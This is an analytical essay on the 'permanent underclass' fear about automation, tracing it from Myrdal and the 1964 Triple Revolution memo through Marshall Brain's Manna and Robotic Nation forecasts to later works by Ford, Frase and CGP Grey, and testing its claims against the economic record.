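# The "permanent underclass" thesis about automation: its origins in fiction and the economic record since

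## What the thesis claims and where the word "underclass" came from

The permanent underclass thesis is the claim that automation will leave a large part of the population permanently out of work, dependent on handouts and unable to rise. Marshall Brain's story *Manna* (2003) is a well-known fictional version, and "permanent underclass" became a catchphrase in Silicon Valley in 2025 and 2026. The fear goes back at least to the early 1960s, when American writers described a permanent jobless class and blamed computers for it, and "underclass" entered American debate as a name for people in that position.

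### Five claims

The thesis runs together five claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

*Scale* is the claim that machines will take most jobs. Strong evidence for it would be machines doing most of the work in most current occupations, in ordinary commercial use. A demonstration that a machine could do a job is much weaker evidence, since employers may still find people cheaper. If, after decades of use, machines had taken over parts of many jobs but few whole occupations, that would count against the claim.

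*No replacement* is the claim that new work will not absorb the people whom machines displace. It needs separate treatment from the claim about scale because something like large-scale displacement has already happened in one part of the economy while new work appeared elsewhere. Farming, forestry, fishing and mining went from 54 percent of the US labour force to 10 percent in 90 years, according to a critic of the automation scare who wrote in the conservative journal Modern Age in the mid-1960s. Over the same period, employment in services such as education, entertainment, travel and medicine more than doubled, to nearly 30 percent of the labour force, because people with more money wanted more of those things. A fall in the share of adults with jobs that continued through good years as well as recessions would support the claim of no replacement, while a steady share as old occupations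 shrank would count against it.

*Order* is the claim that machines replace low-wage service work early, including cooking, serving, cleaning, shelf-stocking, cashiering and driving. We can check it with little more than a record of which occupations machines shrink first. If employers shed clerks and programmers while restaurants were short of cooks, this claim would be wrong, but the thesis's other claims could still be right.

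*Ownership* is the claim that the gains go to those who own the machines. Wages that kept pace with output per worker would count against it. Rising output with flat wages would be consistent with it but would not prove that machines were responsible, since weak unions or a lack of competition between firms can have the same effect.

*Permanence*, the claim that displaced workers and their children cannot recover economically, is the hardest to check. An unemployment rate of 5 percent every year could mean that the same people are out of work each year or that different people are, so researchers have to follow individuals for years, and then follow their children. The findings would support the claim if displaced workers were still jobless or far below their old pay a decade later and their children did worse than comparable children, but not if the workers recovered after two bad years.

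### A town of 100 workers

Some of these tests depend on economic measures that are easy to confuse. Suppose a town has 100 residents aged 25 to 54, all with jobs paying $40,000 a year. Their wages total $4 million and the owners of the town's firms receive another $2 million, so the town's income is $6 million. The firms then buy machines that do ten of the jobs, and the firms' output stays the same. This example ignores the cost of the machines. Of the ten people who lose their jobs, eight find other work in the town at $30,000 a year and two find none.

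*Displacement* means the loss of a task or job because a machine now does it. Here ten people are displaced, and that count doesn't depend on how they fare afterward.

*Technological unemployment* is unemployment that arises when machines replace labour faster than new work appears. In the town, it affects ten people at first and two at the end, when the unemployment rate is 2 percent. But official statistics count people as unemployed only if they have recently looked for work. If the two give up looking, the rate falls to zero out of 98, even though neither has found a job. The *prime-age employment rate*, the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, is 98 percent whether or not the two keep looking. That makes it the better measure for a thesis about people who drop out of work altogether, though it doesn't reflect the pay cut of a quarter that the other eight took.

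The *labour share* is the part of income paid to workers rather than to the owners of capital. In the town, it starts at 67 percent. Afterwards, 90 people still earn $40,000 each and eight earn $30,000 each, for a total of $3.84 million. If the eight produce just enough to cover their wages, the town's income has risen to $6.24 million, the labour share has fallen to about 62 percent, and the owners' income has risen from $2 million to $2.4 million. The ownership claim is therefore true of this town, even though nearly everyone there works.

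Economists have never settled what counts as technological unemployment. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, examined all 153 articles in twelve leading journals that mention the term and found that most definitions were short and imprecise. The *Oxford Dictionary of Economics* definition covers particular workers whose skills a machine has made redundant, so the town has had ten cases. Other economists look only at the overall unemployment rate, which rises by two points in the town, or not at all if two unrelated jobs happen to open up. It is also unclear whether a worker who found a new job after six months was ever technologically unemployed. That matters little for most purposes, but the permanent underclass thesis depends on how long people stay out of work.

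### Myrdal's under-class

Fiction dealt with the theme before the word "underclass" was applied to it. In Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), machines run American industry, a small class of engineers and managers runs the machines, and most other people can choose between the army and a public make-work corps. They have enough to live on but no longer feel that anybody needs them.

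The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal brought "under-class" into American debate eleven years later, in *Challenge to Affluence* (1963). His chapter on this class, printed in Spanish as *Desempleo y pobreza en los Estados Unidos*, begins with the self-made man. He argued that once secondary schooling became common, a person without a diploma could no longer rise to the top of a business. This did little harm at first, because there were plenty of jobs further down. But the demand for schooling then spread through the middling jobs to the bottom, and by the 1960s it had reached unskilled workers and many skilled ones, who had no lower jobs to move into. Employers wanted more educated people, and a displaced labourer, however bright or energetic, could not make up the missing schooling alone.

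Myrdal then argued that the underclass becomes permanent through the family. Jobless parents lose heart, take their children out of school when a casual job turns up, and live in districts with bad schools. The children end up as poorly equipped as their parents, and the class line becomes almost a caste line. Unions can unintentionally make this worse when they protect their members' jobs and employers respond by hiring nobody new.

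Myrdal's forecast was narrower than the one in circulation today. He thought opportunity was widening for most Americans but closing for a minority at the bottom. He expected that minority's lost jobs not to be replaced and its exclusion to be permanent, but he did not expect most jobs to disappear. He also did not think machines alone would cause this exclusion. The economist Brad DeLong (2026), in *READING*, a newsletter post about the book, stresses Myrdal's comparison with Sweden, where the state retrained workers and paid them to move, and where firms automated because labour was scarce.

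Myrdal also supplied the best evidence against his own thesis. During the Great Depression, researchers found that a very high proportion of the unemployed were becoming "unemployables", people no employer would hire. Almost all of them found work when the war revived demand for labour. Myrdal answered that the next boom would create jobs mainly for educated workers. That was a reasonable worry, but he didn't show that it would happen, and a reviewer at the time wrote in The New York Review of Books that the book's central point was "asserted rather than forcefully demonstrated".

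### The Triple Revolution and what followed

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that expressed the same fear on a much larger scale. Myrdal signed it, along with the chemist Linus Pauling, the student activist Tom Hayden and Michael Harrington, who had written a famous book on American poverty. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the committee's word for computers joined to self-regulating machines.

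"The Triple Revolution" is mostly about cybernation. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution argued that Americans got their right to consume by holding a job, and that machines needing hardly any human help would break that link. Displaced workers would fall back on welfare payments and spend little, which would put others out of work. The committee said a "permanent impoverished and jobless class" was already forming. Its argument combines the thesis's claims about scale, no replacement and permanence, and hints at the claim about ownership by remarking that machines absorb a growing proportion of resources. The committee proposed an income for everyone as a matter of right. The later thesis treats handouts as a sign of defeat, but in 1964 the committee saw them as the solution, provided they were generous and unconditional.

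Writers of the period also gave a rough order in which jobs would be automated. The committee expected automation to be especially effective in certain service industries, where it was only beginning. In their foreword to *The Economics of Equality* (1964), a League for Industrial Democracy pamphlet by the civil rights activist Tom Kahn, Harrington and the labour leader A. Philip Randolph wrote that routine, low-paid jobs were the easiest to automate. They saw signs that clerks and executives would be next.

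The committee's best point was about the unemployment rate, then around 5.5 percent. It estimated that more than 8 million people wanted work and had none, twice the official count, because so many had stopped looking, like the two discouraged workers in the town. Its weakest point was about new jobs. Of the 4.3 million jobs that appeared between 1957 and 1962, it credited private industry with creating only about 200,000 "through its own efforts". Government accounted for well over half of the total, but that could still leave more than a million jobs, which the committee must have excluded for a reason it did not explain. The period it chose also included two recessions.

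The White House replied politely on 6 April, pointing to the new war on poverty and to the president's request for a national commission on automation. Johnson (1964) had made that request to Congress about two weeks before the committee wrote, in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker of the House*.

The decade after Myrdal's book was, by DeLong's account, one of the strongest for growth in modern American history, and unemployment fell sharply. The committee had quoted the labour secretary describing an economy of 69 million jobs. Time's *Destitute and desperate in the land of plenty* reported that 90.5 million Americans were at work by August 1977. That increase is very hard to reconcile with the idea that the private sector had stopped creating jobs, although it doesn't prove that a larger share of people had jobs, because the population had also grown. More than 86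 percent of the unemployed in 1977 had been out of work for less than 26 weeks.

Outcomes were worse for the people the committee thought most vulnerable. It had put unemployment among Black teenagers at about 30 percent, and Time reported 39 percent for 1977. Part of the increase must be due to the deep recession of 1973 to 1975, which hit Black workers hardest. Geography also contributed. Chicago had lost 212,000 jobs since 1969 while its suburbs gained 220,000, and poor families often had no car and could not afford suburban rents. So a group of people did get stuck, much as Myrdal had feared, but the jobs that moved to the suburbs were not lost to automation.

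### From joblessness to behaviour

Aponte's *Definitions of the Underclass* found, from a search of the literature, that until the mid-1970s writers who used "underclass" nearly always meant the poor or the persistently poor. Harrington warned in 1969 that a crowded labour market might produce a "hereditary underclass". A Time cover story changed the word's associations after the looting during New York's blackout of July 1977. It described an underclass of 7 to 10 million people, mostly Black and urban, whose values were at odds with the majority's. In magazine articles and a book published in 1981 and 1982, the journalist Ken Auletta concluded that behaviour set this group apart from the rest of the poor, and most later writers followed him. The sociologist William Julius Wilson instead emphasised neighbourhood, arguing that poverty does more damage where it is concentrated. By then, discussions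 of the underclass had largely stopped mentioning machines.

Scholars have disputed this use ever since. Aponte objects that defining the underclass by behaviour assumes that many of the poor are to blame for their poverty, and prefers a definition based on deprivation. According to a Kirkus Reviews summary of *The War Against the Poor* (1995), the sociologist Herbert Gans complained that the label lumped welfare recipients and school dropouts together with street criminals. The sociologist Wacquant goes further in *The Invention of the "Underclass"* (2022), treating talk of an underclass as a racial scare that flourished from 1977 to 1997 and faded after Congress passed welfare reform. Defenders of the term replied that a distinct group existed, with problems that the word "poor" did not describe.

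The behavioural sense of "underclass" persists in the debate about AI. City Journal's 2026 article *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* starts from the policy scholar Isabel Sawhill's 1989 list of hallmarks, which includes violent crime, drug abuse and teen pregnancy as well as joblessness. The article rejects the forecast of mass unemployment and argues that a universal basic income funded by AI would itself create an underclass by paying people to stay out of work. This follows an older argument that blames handouts for the underclass, whereas the automation thesis blames machines and treats handouts as a later response.

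## Marshall Brain's Manna and Robotic Nation

In *Manna*, machines take people's jobs first, and handouts come later as a cheap way to warehouse the unemployed. Marshall Brain was a programmer and businessman in Raleigh, North Carolina, who had founded HowStuffWorks, a website that explains technology to general readers. In 2003 he published the first chapters of *Manna* on his own site, along with *Robotic Nation*, a series of essays that make much the same forecast as nonfiction. In Salon's 2003 profile of him, *Welcome to the machine?*, he called robots "a blessing" because nobody would have to scrub toilets any more, but he worried about how the people who had done that work would live.

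### The headset

Marshall Brain's *Manna* opens in a branch of Burger-G, an invented hamburger chain. Some restaurants are clean and quick and others are chaotic, depending on the manager, so the company pays a consultant to write software that will do the managers' job. The first "robot" is an ordinary PC in a back corner. It takes data from the cash registers, the time clock and buttons that customers press when a bin is full or a toilet is dirty. A synthesized voice then gives each worker one small step at a time through a headset. For example, it tells a worker named Jane to put the wet-floor cone outside the restroom door. She does it, says "OK", and hears the next step.

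Jacob, the 15-year-old narrator, finds that the headset makes the work easier. His father, an airline pilot, is appalled. Worker performance nearly doubles, and Burger-G dismisses more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers, saving nearly $100 million a year, or about $33,000 per manager. Tighter staffing and faster work save another $150 million. The cooks and cleaners, who are paid less, keep their jobs for years afterwards.

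Rival chains install the same software because they can't compete without it, and shops, hospitals and building sites then adopt it too. Later versions call workers in by phone at short notice, fire them for lateness, and time each task. The software tells a worker who takes 4 minutes 10 seconds over a task that the industry average is 3 minutes 30 seconds, and anyone who is consistently slow loses their job.

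The systems then start to exchange records, so when a dismissed worker applies elsewhere, the new employer's software requests the old employer's file. A bad file makes it nearly impossible to get hired. Brain writes that by this stage Manna directs about half of American workers. Pay falls to the legal minimum because each worker's choice is "minimum wage or zero".

The fall in pay is the weakest step in the story's economics. Shared records would expose slow workers, but they would also identify fast ones, and a firm that wanted the best cleaners could offer them a dollar more. Brain prevents that bidding with a large pool of unemployed people, made up of the former managers, office workers whose jobs have moved abroad, and cashiers replaced by self-checkout. The wage collapse therefore depends on high unemployment that exists before any capable robot arrives.

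The robots can already walk and grip, but they can't recognise what is in front of them. A university team builds a $500,000 vision system from 1,000 games consoles and sends a robot across town with a pizza. A few years later a chip company sells a vision module for $8,000. Within a year hundreds of manufacturers are showing robots that cook, clean, drive, stack bricks or stock shelves, and soon Burger-G is testing a restaurant with no staff at the address where workers first wore the headsets. Brain has Manna direct the robots as it used to direct people. The software had already broken the work into steps, so the robots only have to carry them out. About half of American workers are in low-paid service jobs by then, and the big retailers and restaurant chains replace them as fast as they can.

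### Terrafoam

Jacob keeps working longer than most, first as a teacher and then as a school administrator. When Manna dismisses him, it already has data showing that his bank account is nearly empty and that he has no job prospects. Two robots walk him to a bus bound for a welfare dormitory made of terrafoam, a cheap building material of foamed and fired mud. Brain describes each building as a windowless brown cube, 417 feet on each side. Each one held 76,800 people in five-by-ten-foot rooms until the authorities began adding bunk beds to double the number. The food is acceptable and the robots are polite. When residents stray too far, robots turn them back with an excuse, such as a rabid dog in the next zone. Residents who keep going get an injection and wake up in their rooms.

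Residents may leave once they can support themselves, but that requires a job, and Manna controls the jobs. Lack of income alone would not make the class permanent, because tens of millions of people without incomes could still vote themselves a share of what the robots produce. Brain rules this out by allowing only candidates backed by the rich on the ballot. He also rules out revolt. Cameras and microphones cover nearly every public space, the state jails anyone who discusses a protest, and the security forces are robots, so the rulers don't depend on police or soldiers who might refuse an order.

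Automation explains the lost incomes and robotic police in *Manna*, but not the surveillance, which began as a response to terrorism. It only partly explains the sham elections, which Brain attributes to wealth that concentrated very quickly. So the permanence of the underclass is largely a political forecast, and it owes little to the mechanism Myrdal described, in which poor schooling passes from parents to children. Jacob's master's degree doesn't help him. Brain writes little about children in the dormitories, where some residents suspect that the authorities are putting contraceptives in the river.

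### The Australia Project

After a year, two women visit Jacob and tell him that his father once bought him two shares in 4GC, Inc. Its founder had sold a billion shares at $1,000 each. He used the $1 trillion to buy land in the Australian outback, along with mines and factories, and to build automated plants to make robots. Australia's citizens later merged their country with the project.

In Brain's scheme a person can use only one share, so nobody can accumulate them. Each shareholder receives 1,000 credits a week and does not have to work. The credits ration resources. An outfit costs 6 credits, and most housing costs 100 to 500 a week. Robots make everything, using recycled materials and solar and wind power.

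Similar robots do the work in both countries, but who owns them differs. One of the women, Linda, tells Jacob that ownership in America is "ultimately" why he is in terrafoam, because a small group that owns all the resources has everyone else at its mercy. The contrast clearly illustrates the claim that the same machines could produce either a leisured population or a captive one, depending on who owns them, but it isn't evidence for the claim because Brain invented both countries.

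The details are less reassuring than Brain seems to have intended. The founder makes a billion people self-sufficient for about $600 billion, or $600 each, roughly three weeks' full-time pay at the American minimum wage in 2003. That is believable only if robots can build more robots at almost no cost. Jacob escapes the underclass because his father had money to invest, and his roommate Burt escapes because Jacob has a spare share, so escape depends on inheriting capital or having a friend who did. The project also logs everyone's movements and retrains offenders. In the last chapter, some people live almost entirely in virtual reality, while Jacob settles in an imitation colonial village, where he grows his own food and makes clay pots without needing to be paid for his work.

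### Forecasts with dates

*Manna* originally had dates too. A forum post from 31 August 2003, *robotic doom?*, quotes an opening line that dates the first headset to "May 17, 2010". In another early copy, pilots are gone by 2015, the cheap vision chip goes on sale in 2023, large retailers are replacing their staff by 2030 and the dormitories are full in 2050. A copy of the fifth chapter, *The Australia Project* (2006), dates the project's founding to 2012. The version on Brain's site has none of these years and opens on "May 17".

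The essays on the site do give years, which makes them much easier to check. *Robotic Nation* sets out the long timetable, *Robots in 2015* describes an earlier wave, and *Robotic Freedom* proposes a remedy.

| Forecast | Date | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| Self-service machines eliminate 5 million retail jobs | Over fifteen years from 2001 | *Robotic Nation* |
| Airlines begin to fly without pilots | As early as 2015 | *Robotic Nation* |
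| Large retailers lay off 10 million people | Over about five years from 2015 | *Robots in 2015* |
| Fully automated shops become a reality | About 2020 | *Robotic Freedom* |
| Humanoid robots start replacing fast-food workers and cleaners | About 2030 | *Robotic Nation* |
| The first completely robotic fast-food restaurant opens | 2031 | *Robotic Nation* |
| Most restaurants are completely robotic | 2040 | *Robotic Nation* |
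| Over half the American workforce is unemployed | 2055 | *Robotic Nation* |

Brain's retail forecasts are hard to reconcile. In one essay shops lose 5 million jobs over fifteen years, and in another they lose twice as many in five. He expected pilots, rather than low-wage workers, to be the first large group to lose their jobs, because they were expensive (senior pilots could earn $250,000 a year) and autopilots already did much of the flying. He expected restaurant, shop and cleaning jobs to follow once robots could see.

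Brain based his timetable on computing power. He extended the trend of the previous twenty years and concluded that a $1,000 home computer would match the processing power of a human brain by about 2040. He admitted that good vision software didn't yet exist, but predicted significant progress within twenty years. Brain reminded readers who found his forecast absurd that only 51 years separated the Wright brothers' first flight from the B-52 bomber. The example is a fair reply to the claim that such rapid change is impossible, but it doesn't show that robots would develop on the same schedule.

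Brain estimated job losses industry by industry, starting from a census count of 114 million employees in 2000. He expected robots to take 6 million jobs in construction, 16 million in manufacturing, 3 million in transport, 15 million in wholesale and retail, and 10 million in hotels and restaurants. He described the total as "over 50 million" and concluded that robots would very likely hold over half of American jobs by about 2050. But his figures add up to exactly 50 million, or 44 percent of 114 million, and passing half would have required more than 7 million further losses. He may have had those in mind, since he called his total conservative and also expected robots in hospitals, schools and offices, but he didn't count them. The census figure covers people who worked for companies, so it probably leaves out many government workers and the self-employed, and including them would lower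 the percentage further.

Brain also argued that no new work would replace these jobs. Robots would assemble and repair other robots, and companies would order them online without a salesperson. Programming and engineering would go to India and other countries with lower wages, though people would still be doing that work, so this is a point about trade. He also asked why, if the economy could invent tens of millions of better jobs, it wasn't already doing so for people who flipped burgers. A sceptic could have asked the same thing about farm labourers a century earlier, and their descendants did find other work. Brain's best argument is that a general-purpose robot could learn the new jobs as well as the old ones, whereas a tractor could replace a farmhand but couldn't do the work of a shop or an office.

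### The jobless recovery

The American economy of 2003 made Brain's predictions easier to believe. A recession had ended in November 2001 and output had grown since, but employment had not recovered. The Congressional Research Service's *The "Jobless Recovery" From the 2001 Recession* (2003) reported that private employment outside farming fell by 1.2 million between that November and July 2003. The phrase "jobless recovery" dated from the early 1990s, when hiring had also been slow after a recession. Brain wrote that there was "no mystery" about the lack of jobs, which was what one should expect in a robotic nation. When an economist blamed it on rising worker productivity, Brain told his readers that the term meant robots.

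Brain relied partly on press reports of a New York Fed study that explained the weak hiring differently. Groshen and Potter, in *Has Structural Change Contributed to a Jobless Recovery?* (2003), found that permanent job losses had outnumbered temporary layoffs in the recession. They suggested that hiring was slow because workers had to move from some industries to others. They counted a job loss as permanent if the employer would not call the worker back, even if the worker later found another job, whereas the permanent underclass thesis requires that workers never find one. A Chicago Fed article published that December, *Can Sectoral Labor Reallocation Explain the Jobless Recovery?* (2003), found that shifts between broad industries did not adequately explain the weak hiring. Economists had not agreed on a cause, and Brain had little evidence that robots were responsible.

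Brain also hedged in *Robotic Nation FAQ*, where he allowed that growth might bring unemployment down in 2003 and 2004 because the robotic revolution had barely begun. The caveat was sensible, but it made the jobless recovery weak evidence for his forecast, since a hiring boom would have been just as consistent with it.

### The $25,000 stipend

Brain thought robots would speed up a concentration of income already under way. By his figures, the richest fifth of American households received 40 percent of all income in 1960 and 50 percent in 2000, and he expected their share to rise to 60 and then 70 percent. He argued, for example, that if Wal-Mart replaced a million of its 1.3 million employees with robots, their wages would go to executives and shareholders.

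Brain's claim that owners would keep the gains from automation is hard to reconcile with his account of why robots would spread. He wrote that firms would have to automate because the first airline or shop to do so would undercut the others. But if competition is that fierce, it should also pass much of the saving to customers, and Brain himself expected air fares to fall once the pilots were gone. Owners keep the gains only where something protects them from competitors. He replied in the FAQ that most of the money from higher productivity was already going to the wealthy, and that cheaper bread is no use to a person with no income.

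His remedy was to pay every citizen $25,000 a year, whether or not they worked. The money would come from a central account with many sources, including fines on companies, auctions of radio spectrum, heavy taxes on very high incomes and a national mutual fund that might receive a fifth of the shares in every company. Advertisements on the backs of banknotes would raise about $25 a person. His working model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which had paid each Alaskan about $1,500 from oil revenue in 2002. He doubted that the country would shorten the working week or expand welfare enough, and he disliked make-work jobs.

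Giving $25,000 a year to each of nearly 300 million people would cost about $7.5 trillion a year, when the whole American economy produced about $10 trillion. Brain answered that the payment would start at $500 and grow over one to two decades. He expected people to spend the money and the economy to expand, soon producing $20 trillion. This is unconvincing, because money taken from one person and given to another adds to spending only if the second person spends more of it, and extra spending raises output only while there are idle workers and factories to meet it. In *Relax, Wage Slaves*, a newspaper commentary, Brain (2003) made the better suggestion that the payment rise with what the robots produce. A stipend of this size was unaffordable in the economy of 2003, but it would be affordable if robots really did multiply output.

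The stipend is also a much milder reform than the Australia Project. In Australia everyone has an equal claim on the machines, whereas under the stipend private owners keep them, as Brain stressed when readers called him a socialist. Of his proposals, only the mutual fund would do much to spread ownership. If ownership stays concentrated and wealth brings political control, the owners could stop the payments. In *Manna* the government similarly stops sending welfare cheques, having decided that giving recipients choices is expensive, and houses them in terrafoam instead.

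Brain's essays suggest a reason owners might not go that far. Mass unemployment is "good for no one", he wrote, because businesses need customers with money. In the story, Burt takes the opposite view, telling Jacob that the rich "have no need for us anymore". Owners who depend on mass spending have a selfish reason to support a stipend. But if robots can make whatever the owners want, that reason disappears, and the public has to win its share through politics while it still has some power.

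James Hughes, a sociologist who ran the World Transhumanist Association, welcomed the proposal. In *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future*, Hughes (2003) linked it to the Triple Revolution committee's guaranteed income and to the roboticist Hans Moravec's idea of gradually lowering the pension age until pensions began at birth. Hughes contrasted Brain with the economist Robin Hanson, who had imagined computer copies of human minds driving most wages down to subsistence and advised people to own shares. Hanson and Brain agreed that income would come mainly from owning things, but Hanson's advice is little help to people who have nothing to invest.

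### The objections of 2003

*Robotic Nation* drew 1,457 comments on the technology site Slashdot in July 2003. In Slashdot's *Will Humanoid Robots Take All the Jobs by 2050?* (2003), one of the first commenters pointed out that people had expected cash machines to replace bank tellers, yet banks were still hiring them. Another replied that local banks had cut tellers' hours and that some charged customers to see one. One commenter predicted millions of jobs in making robots, and another asked why robots couldn't work in the robot factory. Another wanted to own a robot and collect the pay for its work, which led someone to ask why a company wouldn't buy its own.

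Techdirt's *How Robots Will Steal Your Job* (2003) accused Brain of assuming "a static world" in which lost jobs lead to no new ones, and recalled earlier fears that robots would replace the workers in car factories. It also reported that he had applied for a patent on an automated system for managing "humans and machines" in shops and fast-food restaurants. The application may help explain his motives, but it doesn't affect whether he was right. A month later, the same site's *Are We All Destined To Lose Our Jobs To Machines?* (2003) compared his forecast to the prediction of a paperless office, after which people used more paper than before.

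In the FAQ, Brain responded to the argument from history by listing four differences between robots and earlier inventions. He argued that robots threatened half the labour force at once, that the robot industry would hire very few people, that the machines amounted to a "second intelligent species" that would compete for any job, and that productivity gains no longer raised wages.

The claim about half the labour force is weaker than it sounds. As a share of the workforce, Brain's own list of lost jobs is no larger than the earlier decline of farming and mining, though that decline took 90 years and he allowed about 25. When change is slow, much of the adjustment can happen as older workers retire and their children take up other work, but at Brain's pace people would lose jobs in mid-career. He conceded in the same FAQ that the economy might eventually create 50 million new jobs, though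 not "instantaneously". He therefore moved between forecasting a permanent underclass and forecasting a long and painful transition, which is a much more modest claim.

Salon looked for evidence in supermarkets, where Brain thought the robotic revolution had already begun. Greg Buzek, a consultant who helped retailers choose self-checkout systems, said that the Kroger chain had installed more than 5,000 of the machines without displacing a single worker and had moved staff to the deli and fresh-food counters. He had a business interest in saying so, but the grocery workers' union, which disliked the machines, also knew of no layoffs in its stores. This was evidence against Brain's timetable, though not very strong, because the machines were new and a store can cut jobs without layoffs by not replacing people who leave.

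Robert Reich, an economist who had been Bill Clinton's labour secretary, told Salon that the world doesn't have a finite number of jobs to divide up. He expected software and foreign workers to take over routine services, and Americans to move into personal care, which often pays badly, or into research, design and other work that involves solving new problems. He therefore rejected the claim that no new jobs would replace the lost ones, but he was closer to Brain on whether the displacement would be permanent. If a 55-year-old welder lost an assembly-line job to a computerised system, Reich said, "we don't have a pathway for you".

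## Retellings after the 2008 financial crisis

American employers cut more than 8 million jobs in the recession that began in December 2007. Output passed its old peak by 2011, but employment didn't recover until 2014. During those years, phones began taking dictation and Google's cars began driving themselves around California, so people looking for an explanation for the missing jobs could plausibly blame automation.

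The MIT researcher Andrew McAfee offered that explanation in *Are droids taking our jobs?*, a talk at TEDxBoston. He pointed out that the 2000s were the only decade on record in which fewer Americans were working at the end than at the beginning. He also showed that the gap between the number of potential workers and the number of jobs widened enormously during the recession. Like the Triple Revolution committee's count of new jobs, these figures depend heavily on the years chosen. The decade began near the top of a boom and ended near the bottom of the worst slump since the 1930s. A banking crisis would have opened much the same gap even without any improvement in machines.

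### Ford's tunnel

Martin Ford, a software developer in the San Francisco Bay Area, published *The Lights in the Tunnel* in 2009. In *The Robot Revolution and Jobs*, Ford (2014) recalled arguing in the earlier book that robotics and artificial intelligence would put millions of jobs at risk and might threaten prosperity as a whole. He wrote that he was "a relatively lonely voice" for most of the next five years.

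The book takes its title from a thought experiment in which Ford imagines the economy as a tunnel full of moving lights. Each light is a consumer, and its brightness is what that person can spend. Businesses along the walls depend on this light. As machines take over jobs, some lights dim and others go out, so businesses lose customers and cut costs by automating further. Without government help, the people left without work, graduates as well as labourers, have nothing to live on. Ford's proposal would lift them out of poverty, though not return them to jobs. The government would tax back part of what firms save on wages and pay people an income, with more for those who study or do useful civic work.

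Brain's owners grow rich while everyone else gets poorer, but in Ford's version the owners eventually get poorer too, because their customers spend less. Total spending falls, however, only if the shareholders or customers who gain from the saved wages spend less of the money than the workers would have. Governments and central banks can also act to raise weak spending. Policy could therefore fix the slump Ford described, which makes it less hopeless than a class of people whose work nobody needs.

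By the middle of the decade, many more people shared Martin Ford's view. His second book on the subject, *Rise of the Robots*, won the Financial Times and McKinsey prize for business book of the year, according to the World Economic Forum's *Will we see a ‘rise of the robots’?* (2015). The article quoted him as saying that no job was certain to be safe 50 years out.

### Four futures and three fictions

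Peter Frase's *Four Futures*, an essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin in 2011 and a book in 2016, assumes that machines can do nearly all the work. Its four futures differ in whether resources are plentiful or scarce and whether people are roughly equal or live under a ruling class. In the two equal futures, nobody is an outcast, because everyone shares in what the machines make.

In Frase's unequal future with plentiful resources, the rich live by owning patents and copyrights, and charge everyone else for designs that machines could copy almost for free. Other people live on whatever work is left, such as inventing new designs, suing those who copy them and guarding property. Few of them earn enough to pay the fees, so the owners might want the state to hand out money just to keep the fees coming in. In the unequal future with scarce resources, the rich have no use for the poor and some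 reason to fear them. Frase thought the rich might wall them off and eventually kill them. The only way out of either future is political. His scheme is useful because it assumes the same automation in every future, so everything bad in it comes from ownership and scarcity.

Neill Blomkamp's film *Elysium* (2013) is close to the harsher of these. In 2154 the rich live on a space station with machines that cure any disease, while everyone else lives on a crowded, ruined Earth under robot police. People on Earth live on low wages and crime. They can't buy their way out, and the station's defenders shoot down ships that try to land without permission. In the end, rebels rewrite the station's software to count everyone on Earth as a citizen. The film's picture of automation is odd because the hero still has a job, though a terrible one, in a factory assembling the same kind of robots that beat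 him up, work that robots could presumably do.

The closest fit to the permanent underclass thesis is in *The Expanse*, a series of novels that Daniel Abraham and Ty Franck began in 2011 under the name James S. A. Corey, later adapted for television. Earth has about 30 billion people and far too few jobs, and roughly half the population lives on "Basic", a government allowance of food, housing and medical care. Leaving Basic is possible but hard. In *Caliban's War* (2012), a young person has to hold a job for a while before the state will pay for university, to show that the education won't go to waste. The television version includes a man who has waited decades for a place on a training course. Someone whose parents never registered the birth can't draw Basic at all. The writers spend little time on which machines took the work. Rationed education keeps people on Basic, which is nearly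 the mechanism Myrdal described in 1963.

In Cory Doctorow's novel *Walkaway* (2017), the super-rich own almost everything in ordinary society and need few employees. Some of the people they don't need leave for abandoned land, where they use fabricating machines and free designs to make food, clothes and buildings from scrap. When somebody seizes the inn they have built, they walk off and build another. The rich attack in earnest only when these settlers get close to a technology for surviving death. Brain had also imagined machines productive enough for their owners to do without everyone else, but Doctorow's are cheap enough for the people left out to support themselves.

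### Humans Need Not Apply

*Humans Need Not Apply* is a 15-minute nonfiction video essay that CGP Grey posted on YouTube on 13 August 2014. CGP Grey is the pen name of a podcaster and video maker known for short explanatory films. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Bots already dominate the stock exchanges. Your job is next*, reported 1.5 million views within days, and the count had passed 18 million by June 2026.

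Grey begins with tools such as ploughs and tractors, which he calls "mechanical muscles". They did physical work better than people could, so almost nobody now has to grow food. The people they freed could specialise, and everyone ended up better off. Most economists would agree with Grey up to this point. He then introduces "mechanical minds", machines that make decisions, and argues that they reduce demand for human thinking just as engines reduced demand for human strength. Vice's *Why automation today is like computers in the 1980s* quotes him telling viewers that they may think we have been here before, "but we haven't".

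Grey's main example is Baxter, a two-armed factory robot from Rethink Robotics, which closed in 2018. Older industrial robots were expensive, needed specialists to run them, and did one job without being able to see. Baxter could see, learned tasks by watching people do them, and cost less than an average worker's annual pay. Grey argued that it was, like the computers of the 1980s, an early, cheap general-purpose machine. He thought it was worth having even at a tenth of human speed, because it used pennies' worth of electricity an hour and was therefore a hundred times cheaper than a person.

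That sum leaves out the price of the robot. A $25,000 machine that ran day and night for three years would cost about 95 cents an hour to buy. At a tenth of a person's speed, it would need ten hours to do one hour's work, which comes to about $9.50 before repairs, compared with a federal minimum wage of $7.25. So Baxter had to get faster or cheaper before it could undercut even the lowest-paid workers. Rodney Brooks (2013), the roboticist whose company made Baxter, described a more modest role for robots in *Why we will rely on robots*, as collaborators that would free people from dull work, though he had a commercial interest in saying so.

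Grey's better general point, which Norman (2014) quotes in *Humans Need Not Apply*, was that the real change comes from "last decade's stuff getting cheaper and faster". By that standard, viewers could infer little from a clumsy robot in 2014 about whether robots would still be clumsy in 2030.

Grey then turned to driving. Self-driving cars had already covered hundreds of thousands of miles, and he said they didn't have to be perfect, only better than people, who get tired, drink and text. He put transport jobs at about 3 million in the United States and at least 70 million worldwide. The larger figure seems to scale up the American one by population, which assumes that the rest of the world has as many paid drivers per person. Wages make up about a third of many transport companies' costs, so the companies had a strong reason to switch. Grey expected unions to resist and fail. Mic's *A Simple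 Video Explains Exactly Why We All Need to Worry* quotes him as saying, "Workers always lose and economics always wins."

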